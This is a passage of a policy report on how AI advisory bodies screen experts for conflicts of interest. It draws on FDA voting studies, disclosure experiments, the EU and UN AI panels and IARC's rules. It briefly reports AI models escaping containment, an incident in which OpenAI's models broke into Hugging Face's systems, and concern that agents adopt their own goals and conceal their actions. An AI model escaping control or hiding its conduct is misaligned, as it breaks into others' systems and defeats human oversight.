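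The apparent effect of ties also depends on how a tie is defined. Cooper and Riskind (2019), in *Conflicts of Interest on Committees of Experts*, found that members who had ties under the FDA's narrow definition were slightly more likely to vote for approval, but those who had ties under a broader definition were less likely to. Characteristics such as a member's level of expertise explained votes better than ties did.

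Other researchers have asked whether members with ties judge drugs better. *FDA Advisory Committees* (Golec, 2015), a report for a law and economics institute, found that these members were about 40% less likely than others to disagree with an eventual FDA approval. Agreement with the FDA is a poor test of who was right because, according to the health-care publication AJMC, the agency generally follows its committees' advice. The institute's board included a Pfizer lawyer.

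Averages can also hide the few meetings where ties mattered most. In 2005 a committee considered the risks of three painkillers. Members who had taken consulting fees from the makers cast 93% of their votes for the drugs, compared with 56% for members without conflicts. Without the conflicted members, the committee would have recommended taking two of the drugs off the market. Lurie and colleagues describe this meeting but did not include it in their sample because it took place after 2004 and the FDA did not class it as a meeting about a specific product. At a later review of cancer drugs, one of six results would have been different without the conflicted members, according to Pink Sheet's *Cancer Accelerated Approval On Trial*.

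Gentilini, Raymakers and Rand reviewed 18 studies in *Conflicts of Interest in United States Food and Drug Administration Advisory Committees* and called the evidence on how financial ties relate to members' votes mixed. The pattern was much more consistent among members of the public who speak at the meetings. Speakers with financial ties had three to six times the odds of testifying favourably. The difference in percentages is smaller because most speakers favour approval anyway. If 85% of speakers without ties supported a drug, tripling the odds would raise support to about 94%.

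### Companies may choose people who already agree

The public speakers also show why these comparisons are hard to interpret. Lurie and colleagues counted 47 cases in which a sponsor had flown a speaker to a meeting. But a patient whose life a drug has saved will praise it whoever pays for her flight. Mass General Brigham, a hospital group, reports that 99% of patients and relatives with personal experience of a drug supported its approval. A company can therefore get favorable testimony by finding such patients and paying for their travel, without changing their views.

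Companies may choose experts in the same way. Suppose 60 out of 100 experts think the invented release is acceptable, and the developer hires ten of those 60 as consultants. All ten consultants then support the release, compared with 50 of the other 90 experts, or 56%. That gap is wider than the one in the painkiller vote, even though the hiring changed nobody's mind.

Pham-Kanter's results rule out one simple version of this explanation, that ties merely identify people who like drug companies. If that were so, members with ties to several companies should have favoured approval at least as much as members with ties to one, but they did not clearly favour it. A sponsor may still pick advisers who believe in its particular drug, and it would have most reason to do so for its advisory board, where the effect was largest.

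Ties can skew a panel's advice even when developers only hire experts who already agree with them. If the ten consultants filled a panel, they would approve the release unanimously, although 40% of experts oppose it. Making them give up their fees would not change their votes, because the fees did not cause their opinions, so the regulator would have to choose different members.

### Evidence from AI research

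AI research provides evidence about what people with industry ties study and believe, but not about how they would vote on a threshold. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* compared safety papers from leading developers with papers from leading universities. Developers increasingly concentrated on aligning and testing models before release, while attention to problems that appear once models are in use, such as bias, declined. Bak-Coleman and colleagues found that social media researchers with industry ties similarly tended to study topics other than the effects of platform-wide features. If developers shape research in this way, a regulator could get honest advice from every expert and still know little about a harm that few researchers had studied.

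In interviews about automating AI research, developers' staff took the idea more seriously than some academics did. This may be because people who already took it seriously were more likely to join developers, although working with the most capable models may also have persuaded some staff.

It is also unclear which way a tie to a developer would push advice. A developer whose next model is close to a threshold would gain from a looser one, while a developer with strong safeguards might prefer a strict threshold that kept its competitors off the market. In 2025, for example, Anthropic endorsed California's SB 53, while trade groups representing other technology companies opposed it.

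Opposite biases could also cancel out in a study. Suppose ties to one developer make experts ten percentage points more likely to support a strict threshold, and ties to another make them ten points less likely. A researcher who combined two groups of equal size would find no average effect, although both ties had changed votes. The FDA's objection to Lurie's study therefore applies to AI as well. Researchers need to know which company an expert has ties to and what that company stands to gain from each possible decision.

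A regulator could run a better test than any of these by giving experts the same evidence about a model and randomly varying which developer it names. If experts estimated a lower risk when the evidence named a developer they had ties to, their existing views about AI could not explain the difference. The experts would have to find either name believable, so the test would work best with invented evaluation results.

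### What happened when advisers disclosed

Disclosure can correct biased advice only if listeners can work out how far a tie has distorted it. Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005), in *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, tested whether people could do this when estimating the value of coins in jars. The experiment, as reported in Cain's dissertation of the same title, involved 147 students, each acting as an adviser or an estimator. Advisers examined six jars closely and knew that each held between $10 and $30. Estimators saw each jar for about ten seconds from about three feet away, read an adviser's suggestion and guessed the value. They earned more for accurate guesses.

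Some advisers also earned more if the estimator guessed accurately. The others earned more if the estimator guessed high, and only some of their estimators learned about this conflict. The average jar held $18.16.

| What advisers earned more for | Did estimators know? | Average advice | How far advice exceeded the adviser's own estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate guesses | Yes | $16.48 | Less than $1 |
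| High guesses | No | $20.16 | $3.32 |
| High guesses | Yes | $24.16 | More than $7 |

Disclosure more than doubled advisers' exaggeration. Advisers may have felt entitled to exaggerate because the estimators had been warned, or may have raised their figures to offset the scepticism they expected. *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2011) examined both explanations in further experiments.

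Estimators who knew about the conflict did not correct for it enough. They guessed higher than those who did not know, according to AcaWiki's summary of *The Dirt on Coming Clean*. The advice they received was $4 higher on average, so the warning must have made them discount it by less than an extra $4. Later experiments have reproduced disclosure's effect on advisers more reliably than its effect on listeners.

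Even a specific warning may not help. In another experiment that Cain describes, 112 students answered factual questions after seeing a suggested answer that was 50% too high or 50% too low. The experimenters told some of them that the suggestion came from someone who wanted them to answer too high or too low. The suggestions strongly affected the answers, and the warnings made no significant difference.

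Disclosure can also make advice harder to refuse. Loewenstein, Cain and Sah discuss in *The Limits of Transparency* how people may trust an adviser less after she discloses a conflict but feel more pressure to follow her advice. Rejecting it can look like accusing her of dishonesty. The pressure eases when people can decide away from the adviser, which is a reason for a panel to deliberate after a conflicted member has left the room.

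### When disclosure helped

*Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?* (Cain and Banker, 2020) reviews some other experiments in which disclosure made advice less biased. Koch and Schmidt gave listeners feedback after each round, so advisers could gain or lose a reputation for honesty. Church and Kuang let listeners punish advisers for bad advice. Sah found less bias when advisers worked under a professional norm of putting clients first.

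Cain and Banker argue that these experiments made dishonesty unrealistically easy to identify. Koch and Schmidt's advisers knew the true value to within a narrow range, so any advice outside it was plainly a lie. In Church and Kuang's experiment, a listener who chose to punish bad advice always succeeded. The coin-jar advisers had a much wider range and could plausibly claim to believe what they said, as a doctor who consults for a company often can. Cain ran the coin-jar experiments, so he has a professional stake in this argument, but the designs do differ. Deck and Tracy's *Keeping a Clean Reputation* found that compulsory disclosure can make the problem worse even when advisers care about their reputations.

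The coin-jar experiment is artificial too. Students advised strangers about small sums of money, and the listeners had little information beyond that advice and a ten-second look at the jar. Decision Science News' *Honesty, No longer the best policy?* notes that the original researchers cautioned against treating their finding as a general result. A regulator can ask an expert for her data, consult her critics and take months to decide, so it may correct for bias better than the listeners did.

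How well disclosure works for AI probably depends on what the expert is asked. If she predicts that a model will fail a particular hacking test, the regulator can run the test, and a bad prediction will damage her reputation. If she says that the invented release would raise the yearly chance of disaster to 0.3%, when the evidence supports 0.5%, experience is unlikely to expose the mistake, because even at 0.5% the disaster would happen on average only once in 200 years. Disclosure is therefore likely to work worst for the estimates that a risk threshold depends on most.

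### Disclosure, recusal or exclusion

Experts need to declare their ties so that a regulator can decide how to handle them, but publishing the declarations does not make a panel more independent. In January 2002, the FDA began asking panel members at meetings on specific products to disclose the type and value of each tie. Lurie and colleagues found that almost all of them complied, but the rates of ties and recusals barely changed. The new guidance did not ask for competitors' names, and the share of disclosures that named them fell from 54% to 1%. Kanter and Mankowitz (2026) report in *Prevalence of ties to industry-funded organizations among patient and consumer representatives* that the FDA has also paid less attention to the indirect ties of these representatives, some of whom belong to groups that drug companies fund.

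The voting studies support recusal for members with strong ties to the one company whose product is under review, especially if they sit on its advisory board. Recusal would seldom change the result, but it would matter in close votes, and the committee would lose little expertise if other members have the same background. Recusal should cover the discussion as well as the vote, because recounting the votes without a member's own does not remove her influence on colleagues who heard her speak. Lurie and colleagues found that committees with more conflicted members were not significantly more favourable to drugs, but their sample was too small to rule out such influence.

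The case for excluding everyone with any tie is weaker. Cooper and Riskind studied a law that effectively kept conflicted experts off FDA drug committees. Average expertise dropped sharply, and members voted for approval more often, which Congress had not intended. This is a warning about replacing experts with less qualified people, although a committee may also vote for approval more often because it sees better drugs. Exclusion need not always reduce expertise this much. Seven of the 16 committees that Lurie and colleagues studied kept their rates of conflict at or below 20%, which the researchers took as evidence that regulators can find enough independent experts if they try.

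The choice between recusal and exclusion also depends on the panel's job. If the panel reviews one model at a time, an expert who advises a single developer could recuse herself from reviews of that developer's models, and of a competitor's when the decision would affect her developer, and still contribute to other reviews. If the panel sets a threshold for all developers, she would have to recuse herself from every decision about its level, which would amount to excluding her.

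## How do the public bodies advising on AI screen their experts?

The EU and the UN each have a new scientific panel advising on AI. The EU's panel excludes anyone who works for an AI company during their term, while the UN's panel admits such people if they disclose their interests.

The panels also do different jobs. The EU's 60 experts help the Commission's AI Office enforce the AI Act. They advise it on how to test models and which ones pose systemic risk, and they can alert it to new dangers. The UN's 40 experts summarise research for governments and are not allowed to prescribe policy. Neither panel sets a risk threshold, but the EU panel comes closer, because its advice can affect whether a developer has legal duties.

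### An application to the EU panel

A hypothetical computer scientist applies to the EU panel in the summer of 2025. She worked for a frontier developer until 2023 and still owns €8,000 of its shares. She now runs a university laboratory that uses the company's models free of charge.

The European Commission's *Call for Expression of Interest for the Establishment of a Scientific Panel* (2025) asked for a doctorate or equivalent experience, and for expertise in at least one of eight areas, such as cyberattacks or the measurement of training computation. Applicants had until 14 September to send a CV, a statement of motivation and a declaration of interests. The Commission would reject anyone who left the declaration incomplete.

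Nationality also affected who could join the panel. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025) gives each EU country, as well as Norway, Iceland and Liechtenstein, between one and three members if it has suitable applicants. Together, these countries must supply at least four-fifths of the panel, which leaves at most 12 of the 60 places for people from other countries. The Commission filled 11 of those 12, according to its list of members.

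The declaration form covers the previous five years, so the computer scientist must declare her old job. She must also declare the free models, because the form also covers "non-monetary support" to applicants or their research institutions.

She can probably leave out her shares. The question on investments covers only current holdings that exceed €10,000 in one company or carry at least 5% of its votes, so she could own €9,000 of shares in each of four developers, €36,000 in all, and still answer no. A final question covers anything else that could seem to undermine her independence, but she has to judge what belongs there.

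Applicants must also use the form to declare patents, the interests of their spouses, children and parents, and any position, paid or unpaid, in which they defended an opinion on AI. This would include unpaid campaigning. The Commission explains that a declared interest is not necessarily a conflict and that answering yes does not automatically disqualify an applicant.

Commission officials then decide whether she has a conflict. They look for interests that could compromise her independence or that people could reasonably perceive as doing so. This test is close to the reasonable-person standard that Thompson recommends. Officials can also check public sources such as her publications. If they find a conflict, they can reject her, or they can appoint her and exclude her from particular meetings, drafting work, discussions or votes. Applicants who qualify but don't get a place go on a reserve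 list.

The European Commission announced the members it had chosen on 1 June 2026, in *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support*. Members serve two-year terms, which the Commission can renew.

### Assignment, updating and dismissal

A conflict matters most when the Commission assigns tasks. For each task, it can appoint a rapporteur to lead the work and two contributors. In choosing them, it must consult the panel's chair and take possible conflicts into account. Only these three people may see confidential documents the Commission has obtained from a developer at the panel's request. If the computer scientist became rapporteur for a task about her former employer's models, she would have far more influence than her one vote in 60 gives her.

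The panel's voting rules give it some protection against a single conflicted member. A majority of the panel (31 members) must vote to send the AI Office an alert about a dangerous model. A rapporteur who wants documents from a developer needs the support of a third of the panel (20 members), and the AI Office can still refuse the request.

Members must update their declarations whenever their circumstances change, and the form mentions "upcoming activities". If the computer scientist accepts a developer's offer of a job starting next year, she has to report it immediately. It is less clear whether she must report a job application.

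The Commission publishes members' names, CVs and declarations. It may dismiss a member who stops meeting the conditions and appoint someone from the reserve list for the rest of the term. The word "may" leaves the decision to the Commission, even if a member has plainly broken the independence rule.

### What the independence test leaves out

Throughout the term, an expert must be "neither an employee nor in a contractual relationship with such a provider". The call for applications extended this ban back to the day a candidate applied. Bertuzzi (2025) reports in *AI model providers see EU Commission finalize panel of scientific experts* that the final regulation differed significantly from an earlier draft on sensitive matters, including conflicts of interest.

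The test does not cover past jobs. A researcher could resign from a developer one day, apply to the panel the next, and return to the company as soon as her term ended. Neither the regulation nor the call sets a cooling-off period, a fixed wait between the end of a tie and service on the panel. The Commission would know about the old job from her declaration, but it would have to decide for itself whether enough time had passed.

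The test does not mention shares either. The former employee with $2 million of shares, one of the four invented candidates for an earlier panel, would pass it. The Commission could refuse her because of what she declared, but no rule requires it to, and neither document sets a limit on the size of a holding. The decision is therefore left to the Commission's judgement.

Indirect funding is harder to detect. An applicant must declare a grant from a charitable foundation with an interest in AI, but need not say on the form whether the foundation owns part of a developer. The test also does not clearly cover staff of an outside evaluator such as METR, which has used Anthropic's models for free. Any access agreement would be between the two organisations, so an employee might have no contract of her own with the developer. The form should still reveal the free access, because it covers support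 for the applicant's institution.

Some critics wanted a much stricter approach before the Commission had written the rules. In *The hazard of industry influence on the independent scientific panel* (2024), the Irish Council for Civil Liberties told the Commission that AI companies had spent years funding academics and think tanks to influence regulators indirectly. It argued that the Commission could not manage conflicts in such a field and should eliminate them. It thought the Commission could easily find excellent experts without conflicts, since European governments fund so many academics. If there were too few, it suggested moving the conflicted experts to the Advisory Forum, a separate body that includes industry.

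The Commission has partly followed this logic by giving companies their own forum and keeping their employees off the scientific panel. But the AI Act also provides for managing some conflicts. Article 68 requires the AI Office to have procedures "to actively manage and prevent potential conflicts of interest". Eliminating every tie would also exclude laboratories that need access to the companies' models for their research. That would be a serious loss, because the Commission needed people who had recently tested the most capable models.

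### Who counts as a provider

The word "provider" makes the test too broad in some cases and too narrow in others. The AI Act's definition, quoted in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Recital 23*, covers any person, company, public authority or other body that develops an AI system or general-purpose model, or has one developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name, whether or not it charges.

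A university that offers the public a free AI tutor under its own name could therefore be a provider, which would make all its professors employees of a provider. Most members of the panel work at universities. If the Commission applied the definition literally, it might have to exclude a historian of science because her university's computing department had released a tutor.

The ban on contracts has a similar problem, because anyone who pays for a chatbot has a contract with its developer. The regulation probably avoids this by referring to ties "which could affect their independence, impartiality and objectivity", but the call omits those words from its version of the test. Officials almost certainly didn't mean to exclude every subscriber, but even a careful applicant could not have learned from the call which contracts were disqualifying.

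The definition of a provider leaves out organisations that have a large stake in AI but do not offer AI systems. Owning a tenth of a developer does not make an investment fund a provider. Someone who earns most of her income advising that fund could therefore pass the test, even though a strict threshold might cost the fund billions.

A better test would be how much the expert, her employer or its main funders stand to gain or lose from the panel's advice. The professor at the university with the free tutor would normally pass, and the fund's adviser would not. The Commission can already reach both results at its discretion, but a written rule would let candidates and outsiders predict them.

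### What the public can learn about the 60 members

The European Commission has published the biographies and declarations of interests of all 60 members in a single document. The Commission reports that most members work in universities and the rest work for organisations linked to the public sector, independent research or civil society. By that description, none has a main job at an AI company.

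Several members come from the same professional circles. ELLIS (2026), a European network of AI researchers, says ten of its researchers are on the panel. The Institute for Technology and Humanity at Cambridge names three academics from one of its centres, including the panel's chair, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, and two former members of the same centre. Another panel member, Mantas Mazeika, is a research scientist at the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit (CAIS, 2026). Although these affiliations are not conflicts of interest, one donor to a shared institution could create an indirect tie for several members at once, so the Commission needs to look at funders as well as individual declarations.

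The public can see what members declared, but not necessarily how the Commission judged it. The regulation's list of documents to publish does not include the Commission's assessment of each declaration or any restrictions it has placed on a member. Suppose the computer scientist declared her old job and the Commission barred her from working on her former employer's models. Someone who read her declaration might wrongly conclude that the Commission had ignored the job.

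The Commission also takes technical steps to keep the declarations out of search results, so a search for a member's name may not turn up the form. Its promise to publish a form lasts only while the member is serving, and its privacy statement limits storage of the underlying data to the panel's term. These limits protect members and their families, whose interests may appear on the forms, but they also make it difficult to check years later whether an expert who joined a developer had declared a connection to it while advising the Commission.

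It is too early to tell whether the screening works. The panel has discussed what its first work on subjects such as cyber risk and loss of control should cover. According to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*, the panel has also contributed questions to the AI Office's requests for information from OpenAI and Anthropic. The office asked both companies about every case in which a model had escaped containment, including whether the EU was affected and what they had changed since.

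### When a company challenges an expert

A developer that loses a case because of the panel's advice may be able to challenge the decision by pointing to an expert's conflict of interest. A drug company, D & A Pharma, did this successfully in 2024. It had asked the European Medicines Agency to approve Hopveus, a treatment for alcohol dependence. A committee of the agency gave a negative opinion, then gave another after re-examining the application. The European Commission refused approval in July 2020.

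The company complained that the experts were not impartial. It lost in the EU's General Court but won on appeal. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Marketing authorisations for medicinal products* (2024) explains that a member of an expert group consulted by the committee had a conflict of interest, which was enough to undermine the whole procedure. The agency could not avoid its duty of impartiality by requiring the company to prove that the expert was biased. The Court annulled the refusal. It also faulted the agency for consulting a specially assembled group when the company had asked for the agency's standing group on psychiatry.

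According to Global Compliance News' *EU Court of Justice requires EMA to conduct a more thorough check* (2024), the Court held that even an overlap between an expert's functions can compromise an agency's impartiality, no matter how well the expert behaves. The same principle would probably apply if the Commission relied on the AI panel to classify a model or restrict its sale, although the case concerned medicines and the panel advises on many matters that lead to no formal decision. The Irish Council for Civil Liberties cited the judgment when it warned that developers would successfully challenge decisions if the panel was not impartial.

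This gives the Commission a strong reason to screen carefully, but mainly against conflicts that could hurt a developer. A company could sue if an expert with ties to a rival helped to restrict its model. It would have no reason to complain if an expert with ties to the company itself helped to persuade the Commission not to restrict it, and people exposed to the risk could rarely sue.

One remedy would be to let anyone submit evidence of an undeclared tie and to require the Commission to publish a reasoned answer. This would take little work because the declarations are already public. It would also help the Commission find mistakes before a developer's lawyers do.

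### The UN panel

The UN's rules require more disclosure from candidates than many ordinary policies do, but they don't specify which interests are disqualifying. The founding resolution, the UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), requires all candidates to disclose every financial, professional and personal conflict of interest when they are nominated. Those appointed must keep disclosing conflicts throughout their three-year terms. An earlier draft only encouraged disclosure.

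The resolution bars employees of the UN system from serving and allows no more than two members to share a nationality or an affiliation. A developer's chief scientist is eligible, and one company could supply two of the 40 members. Four current members work mainly for large US technology firms and would fail the EU's test if their employers offer AI systems.

There are good reasons to include some of them. The panel describes the state of the science and has no power over any company, so a biased member can do less direct harm than one on a body that advises a regulator on enforcement. People inside the companies also know things about frontier models that never appear in published research. On the other hand, governments may use the panel's reports to decide which dangers to regulate, so a company can gain a great deal if a report plays down a danger.

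While governments were still negotiating, the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI Input* (2025) suggested a compromise in which each working group could include up to three experts with ties to industry, and companies would have a separate advisory council. The resolution adopted neither idea. Unlike a limit for the whole panel, a limit per working group prevents the industry's experts from gathering in the one group that writes about their employers' products.

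According to the United Nations' *FAQ*, more than 2,600 people from over 140 countries applied, or about 65 for each place, so a shortage of applicants does not explain the choice of members. The Secretary-General recommended 40 applicants, and the General Assembly appointed them in February 2026. However, the selection had to balance expertise, discipline, region and gender, and most applicants may have known little about how companies build frontier models.

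According to the same document, the UN keeps the panel independent by requiring members to disclose any interest that could create a conflict and to serve in a personal capacity, not as representatives of their employers. The document does not explain who reviews the disclosures or what happens if someone finds a conflict. The personal-capacity rule is useful because an employer cannot officially instruct a member, but the employer still pays her salary and can affect her career.

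Part of the problem began in the negotiations. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* explains that governments could not agree on detailed principles and settled for a vague resolution that did not describe how the panel would set its rules of procedure. Member states of the UN-backed panels on climate change and biodiversity decide such rules, including those on conflicts of interest.

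### The dispute over undisclosed interests

The UN Scientific Panel on AI published its preliminary report in the summer of 2026. Researchers at Umeå University in Sweden soon criticised it in *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence* (Tucker, Dignum and colleagues, 2026). They pointed out that the report included no declarations of individual members' interests. The report named the panel's funders (the governments of Germany, Japan and Spain, and the Omidyar Network Fund) but gave no amounts or conditions.

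Tucker and colleagues wrote that the missing information was not evidence that anyone had captured the panel, and that they did not doubt the members' integrity. They wanted the UN to publish each member's interests and set up a standing committee on conflicts of interest, with rules on when members must withdraw. They also disclosed that one of them, Dignum, had belonged to the UN advisory body that proposed the panel.

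Their criticism is persuasive because publication would take the UN little effort. Candidates have already had to declare their interests in writing, so the UN would mostly be releasing documents it should hold, perhaps with private details about relatives removed. In the EU, 60 experts accepted publication as a condition of joining, which weakens any objection from the UN that some experts would refuse to serve if they had to publish their finances.

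Tucker and colleagues also objected that the panel relied heavily on evidence from developers and organisations close to them, even though the panel had warned in its report about companies assessing themselves. Screening members cannot solve this problem, because even a panel with no ties to the companies would get much of its evidence from them. But the panel could state which findings depend on a developer's own tests.

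On 21 September the panel released a short assessment of the incident in which OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's systems. The United Nations' *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026) reports the panel's finding that basic cybersecurity practices had been overlooked. The panel was more worried that current training methods can lead AI agents to adopt their own goals and conceal what they do.

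Four days later, the British news outlet Byline Times published an investigation of the panel. *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel's Ties* (Ahmed, 2026) alleged that the panel had close ties to donors who had financed the AI companies it assessed, naming OpenAI and Anthropic. According to Ahmed, the UN acknowledged "conflicts" of interest in response. In its published answers, the UN takes the general position that compulsory disclosure and service in a personal capacity help keep the panel's advice impartial.

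An acknowledged conflict does not show that anyone gave biased advice, and some ties to a company's funders matter more than others. Someone who donated to OpenAI in its early years as a non-profit may own none of it today, while an investor in Anthropic gains if the company becomes more valuable.

The panel's criticism of OpenAI might suggest that the alleged ties did not soften its assessment, but nobody knows what a different panel would have written. If the UN published itemised declarations, readers could judge each tie. Without them, readers have only a newspaper's allegations and the UN's general assurances.

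### One scientist on three bodies

Yoshua Bengio, a prominent AI researcher, co-chairs the UN panel with the journalist Maria Ressa and sits on the EU panel. He also chairs the International AI Safety Report, a review of the evidence on the risks of general-purpose AI. Governments commissioned the report after a 2023 summit in Britain. The UN lists him as a professor at the Université de Montréal, founder of the Mila research institute and co-president of LawZero, a non-profit that researches safer ways to build AI.

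None of this suggests misconduct. Governments want advice from leading scientists, and several chose the same scientist. Someone who knows the evidence from one review can also save another body a lot of work.

The overlap makes agreement between the bodies less informative. One person helps to lead two of the groups and belongs to the third, so a mistake in his view of the evidence could affect all three, even though a government may count their conclusions as independent opinions. The effect is probably smallest on the EU panel, where he has one vote in 60. Tucker and colleagues raised a related concern about the UN report, whose emphasis on frontier AI and catastrophic risk matched the research agendas of some of the UN panel's most prominent members. They asked the panel to explain how it had chosen its priorities.

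The OpenAI incident shows how roles on the UN and EU panels could overlap. The UN panel assessed the incident in September, and the EU panel later contributed questions about it to a regulator that may take enforcement action. If the Commission fined OpenAI, the company could argue that an expert who had already published conclusions about the incident should not have advised on the case. The argument might fail, since scientists routinely publish their views, and a view based on evidence is different from a financial stake. The Commission could avoid the dispute by choosing a rapporteur and contributors who had not worked on the UN's assessment.

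The EU defines "provider" broadly enough that LawZero would count as one if it released an AI system to the public, even for free. The Commission would then have to decide whether Bengio's post there could affect his impartiality. Many academics on the panel could face the same question about their own universities.

The safety report's group of advisers is closer to the UN's model than to the EU's. Governments nominate its members, and the UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety expert advisory panel members* gives each person's name, country and job. Most of the advisers work for public bodies, but Japan's is Hiroaki Kitano, chief technology officer of Sony. He would probably be ineligible for the EU panel because Sony sells products that use AI. The list does not include members' shares, grants or consultancies.

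### Independence from governments

An expert with no ties to any company may still depend on a government. Stricter rules about industry money can make this problem worse, because a panel that turns away everyone funded by developers will have more members who depend on public employers and grants.

A government may also have a stake in the findings. It may want strict findings about a foreign company's model and lenient ones about a domestic company's, or support for a decision it has already made. A declaration form that covers only ties to companies will not reveal this.

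The EU panel is more independent of developers than of the Commission. The Commission chooses the members, judges their conflicts, assigns most of their tasks and can dismiss them. The AI Office helps run the panel's secretariat and decides whether to act on its alerts. The office also pays rapporteurs and contributors only for tasks it requested, so members who prepare an alert on their own initiative are not paid for it. However, the AI Act forbids members to take instructions from anyone, including the Commission. Members have some practical means of acting independently, because a majority of the panel can vote to send an alert that the Commission did not ask for and might find embarrassing.

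According to the United Nations, the findings of its AI panel are not subject to UN review or approval, and the secretariat does not direct the panel's scientific work. By contrast, governments approve the climate panel's summary for policymakers line by line. But UN member states appointed the AI panel's members, and the General Assembly can reconsider whether to continue the panel when it reviews the UN's digital agreement in 2027. Members who want the panel to continue therefore have a reason not to offend too many governments before then.

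The Council on Foreign Relations reports that member states did not want the UN Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies to run the panel's secretariat, and looked to a wider group of UN agencies instead. In practice, that office coordinates the secretariat, with staff from two other agencies. Tucker and colleagues want a firm separation between the office, which has its own policies to promote, and the panel's science. They also suggest that donors pay into a common fund, so that no government's money supports a particular piece of work.

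The problem is clearest at CAISI, the US testing centre. Its staff are government employees, so federal law bars them from working on matters that affect their own finances unless they get official permission, called a waiver. This rule deals with many ties to developers. But the centre is part of the Commerce Department, which promotes American industry and whose secretary signed the June order against Anthropic. A tester who owns no shares may still know which result the department's leaders would prefer.

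Officials in a hurry to restrict a model might press for alarming results, while officials worried about competition from China might press for reassuring ones. This risk comes from the centre's place in government and is not evidence of misconduct by its staff. Congress could reduce it by giving the centre's director a fixed term and by letting the testers publish their findings, with dangerous details removed, without the secretary's approval. The UN panel already has a similar freedom to publish, although it does not test models and has access to less secret information.

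### The rules compared

The EU's rules are the strictest about companies and the most open about individual experts. None of the four arrangements gives people at risk a good way to challenge an expert whose ties might make the advice too lenient.

| Body | Who screens | What the rules bar | What the public can see | Who can object |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU scientific panel | The European Commission | Working for an AI provider, or having a contract with one that could affect independence, during the term | Names, CVs and declarations of interests | A developer, by challenging a decision based on the advice in court |
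| UN scientific panel | The Secretary-General recommends members and the General Assembly appoints them | UN employment, and more than two members with the same affiliation or nationality | Names and funders, but no individual declarations with the preliminary report | Member states, when they appoint members or review the panel |
| International AI Safety Report's advisers | The governments that nominate them | Company jobs are allowed | Names, countries and jobs | Outsiders have no obvious route |
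| CAISI | The Commerce Department, under federal ethics law | Work that affects an employee's own finances, without a waiver | Senior officials' financial disclosures, while most other staff's are confidential | Anyone can complain to the department's inspector general, who need not investigate |

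## What can be done when the best experts work for developers?

The EU keeps developers' employees off its scientific panel, while the UN admits them to its own. Without them, a panel may misread a developer's tests, because few outsiders have trained a frontier model. But if they join, the panel may favour their employers, and people who lose out from its advice will have reason to suspect that it did. Medicine and climate science have faced the same dilemma for decades. Most of the remedies in those fields let conflicted experts share what they know but limit their power over the conclusion.

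### When conflicted experts improve an estimate

Suppose a regulator wants to know what percentage of an amateur hacker's attacks would succeed with a new model's help. Four independent experts each give an estimate. Their estimates are right on average, but each has a standard deviation of 10, so it typically misses by about 10 percentage points. Accuracy is often measured by mean squared error, the average of the squared misses, which is 10² = 100 for one expert. If the experts' errors are unrelated, they partly cancel out, and the average of the four estimates has a mean squared error of 100 ÷ 4 = 25.

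Four experts with ties to the developer now join. Their estimates vary just as much, but they also share a bias of b points, perhaps towards making the model look safe. With eight people, the squared error from random variation falls to 100 ÷ 8 = 12.5. Half the panel is biased, which shifts the average by b/2 and adds b²/4, for a total of 12.5 + b²/4.

The larger panel is more accurate if this total is below 25, which is true when the bias b is less than about 7.1 points. Including the conflicted experts therefore helps the regulator if their bias is 4 points, which gives an error of 16.5, but not if it is 10 points, which gives an error of 37.5.

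Superior knowledge raises the break-even bias only modestly. It would be about 8.3 if the conflicted experts' random errors were half as large, and about 8.7 if they made none. Giving these experts less weight helps more. Even with a bias of 10 points, the error falls to about 21 if their average counts for one-sixth of the result and the independent experts' average for the rest.

A regulator cannot apply these formulas directly, because it doesn't know b. The studies of FDA votes differ on how much ties change advice, and nobody has measured the effect for AI risk. The experts' errors are also probably correlated, since all eight may rely on the same test results from the developer. If the correlation between any two experts' errors is 0.5, four independent experts have an error of 62.5, and adding four more reduces it only to 56.25, before counting any bias. The break-even bias then drops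 to 5.

Squared error also penalises an underestimate and an overestimate of the same size equally, although underestimating a catastrophic risk is usually worse. Even an accurate estimate does not make a decision legitimate. A person exposed to the risk can't measure b either. She knows only that half the panel had a reason to favour the developer, so she could reasonably refuse to take the panel's accuracy on trust.

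### Experts who may speak but not vote

The International Agency for Research on Cancer (IARC), part of the World Health Organization, judges whether substances can cause cancer. Many specialists on a chemical have worked for companies that make or use it. IARC therefore has a separate role of "invited specialist" for people who have critical knowledge but a serious conflict of interest (IARC, 2019).

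IARC's invited specialists join the discussions and may help write the section on how people are exposed to the substance. They may not write anything that describes or interprets the cancer data, take part in the evaluation, or chair a meeting. IARC invites them only when necessary and in limited numbers. Ordinary members, who do evaluate the evidence, should avoid paid work related to the substance until IARC publishes the full volume.

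About two months before a meeting, IARC publishes the participants' names, affiliations and a summary of their interests, so that outsiders can report anything missing. The participant list for IARC's *Advisory Group to Recommend an Update to the Preamble* (2018) gave an email address for such reports. It also disclosed that an observer worked for a consulting firm that had done research for the American Beverage Association, and that the association had supported her travel.

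An AI panel could use the same division of labour. A developer's engineer might explain how the company trained a model and draft the description of its safeguards, while independent members judged whether the model had crossed a threshold. This boundary would be harder to enforce than in cancer research, because the way an AI test is described can settle much of how it is interpreted. For example, if the engineer writes that the testers had enough time to find the model's most dangerous abilities, the panel has little left to decide.

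Industry groups find IARC too strict. The American Chemistry Council, which represents chemical manufacturers, has complained that IARC only lets experts from outside universities and research institutes observe. That complaint leaves out the invited specialists, who can speak and write. A critic who finds IARC too lenient could object that these specialists can also persuade the people who vote.

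### The Hopveus judgment

The EU's highest court, the Court of Justice, took that second worry seriously in *D & A Pharma v Commission and EMA* (2024), case C-291/22 P, which was about Hopveus, a treatment for alcohol dependence. The case concerned two members of a group that had advised the European Medicines Agency. One was also a principal investigator in the European trial of AD 04, another company's drug for alcohol dependence, and that company could have gained a great deal if Hopveus was refused. The other was a consultant to the drug companies Lundbeck and Janssen.

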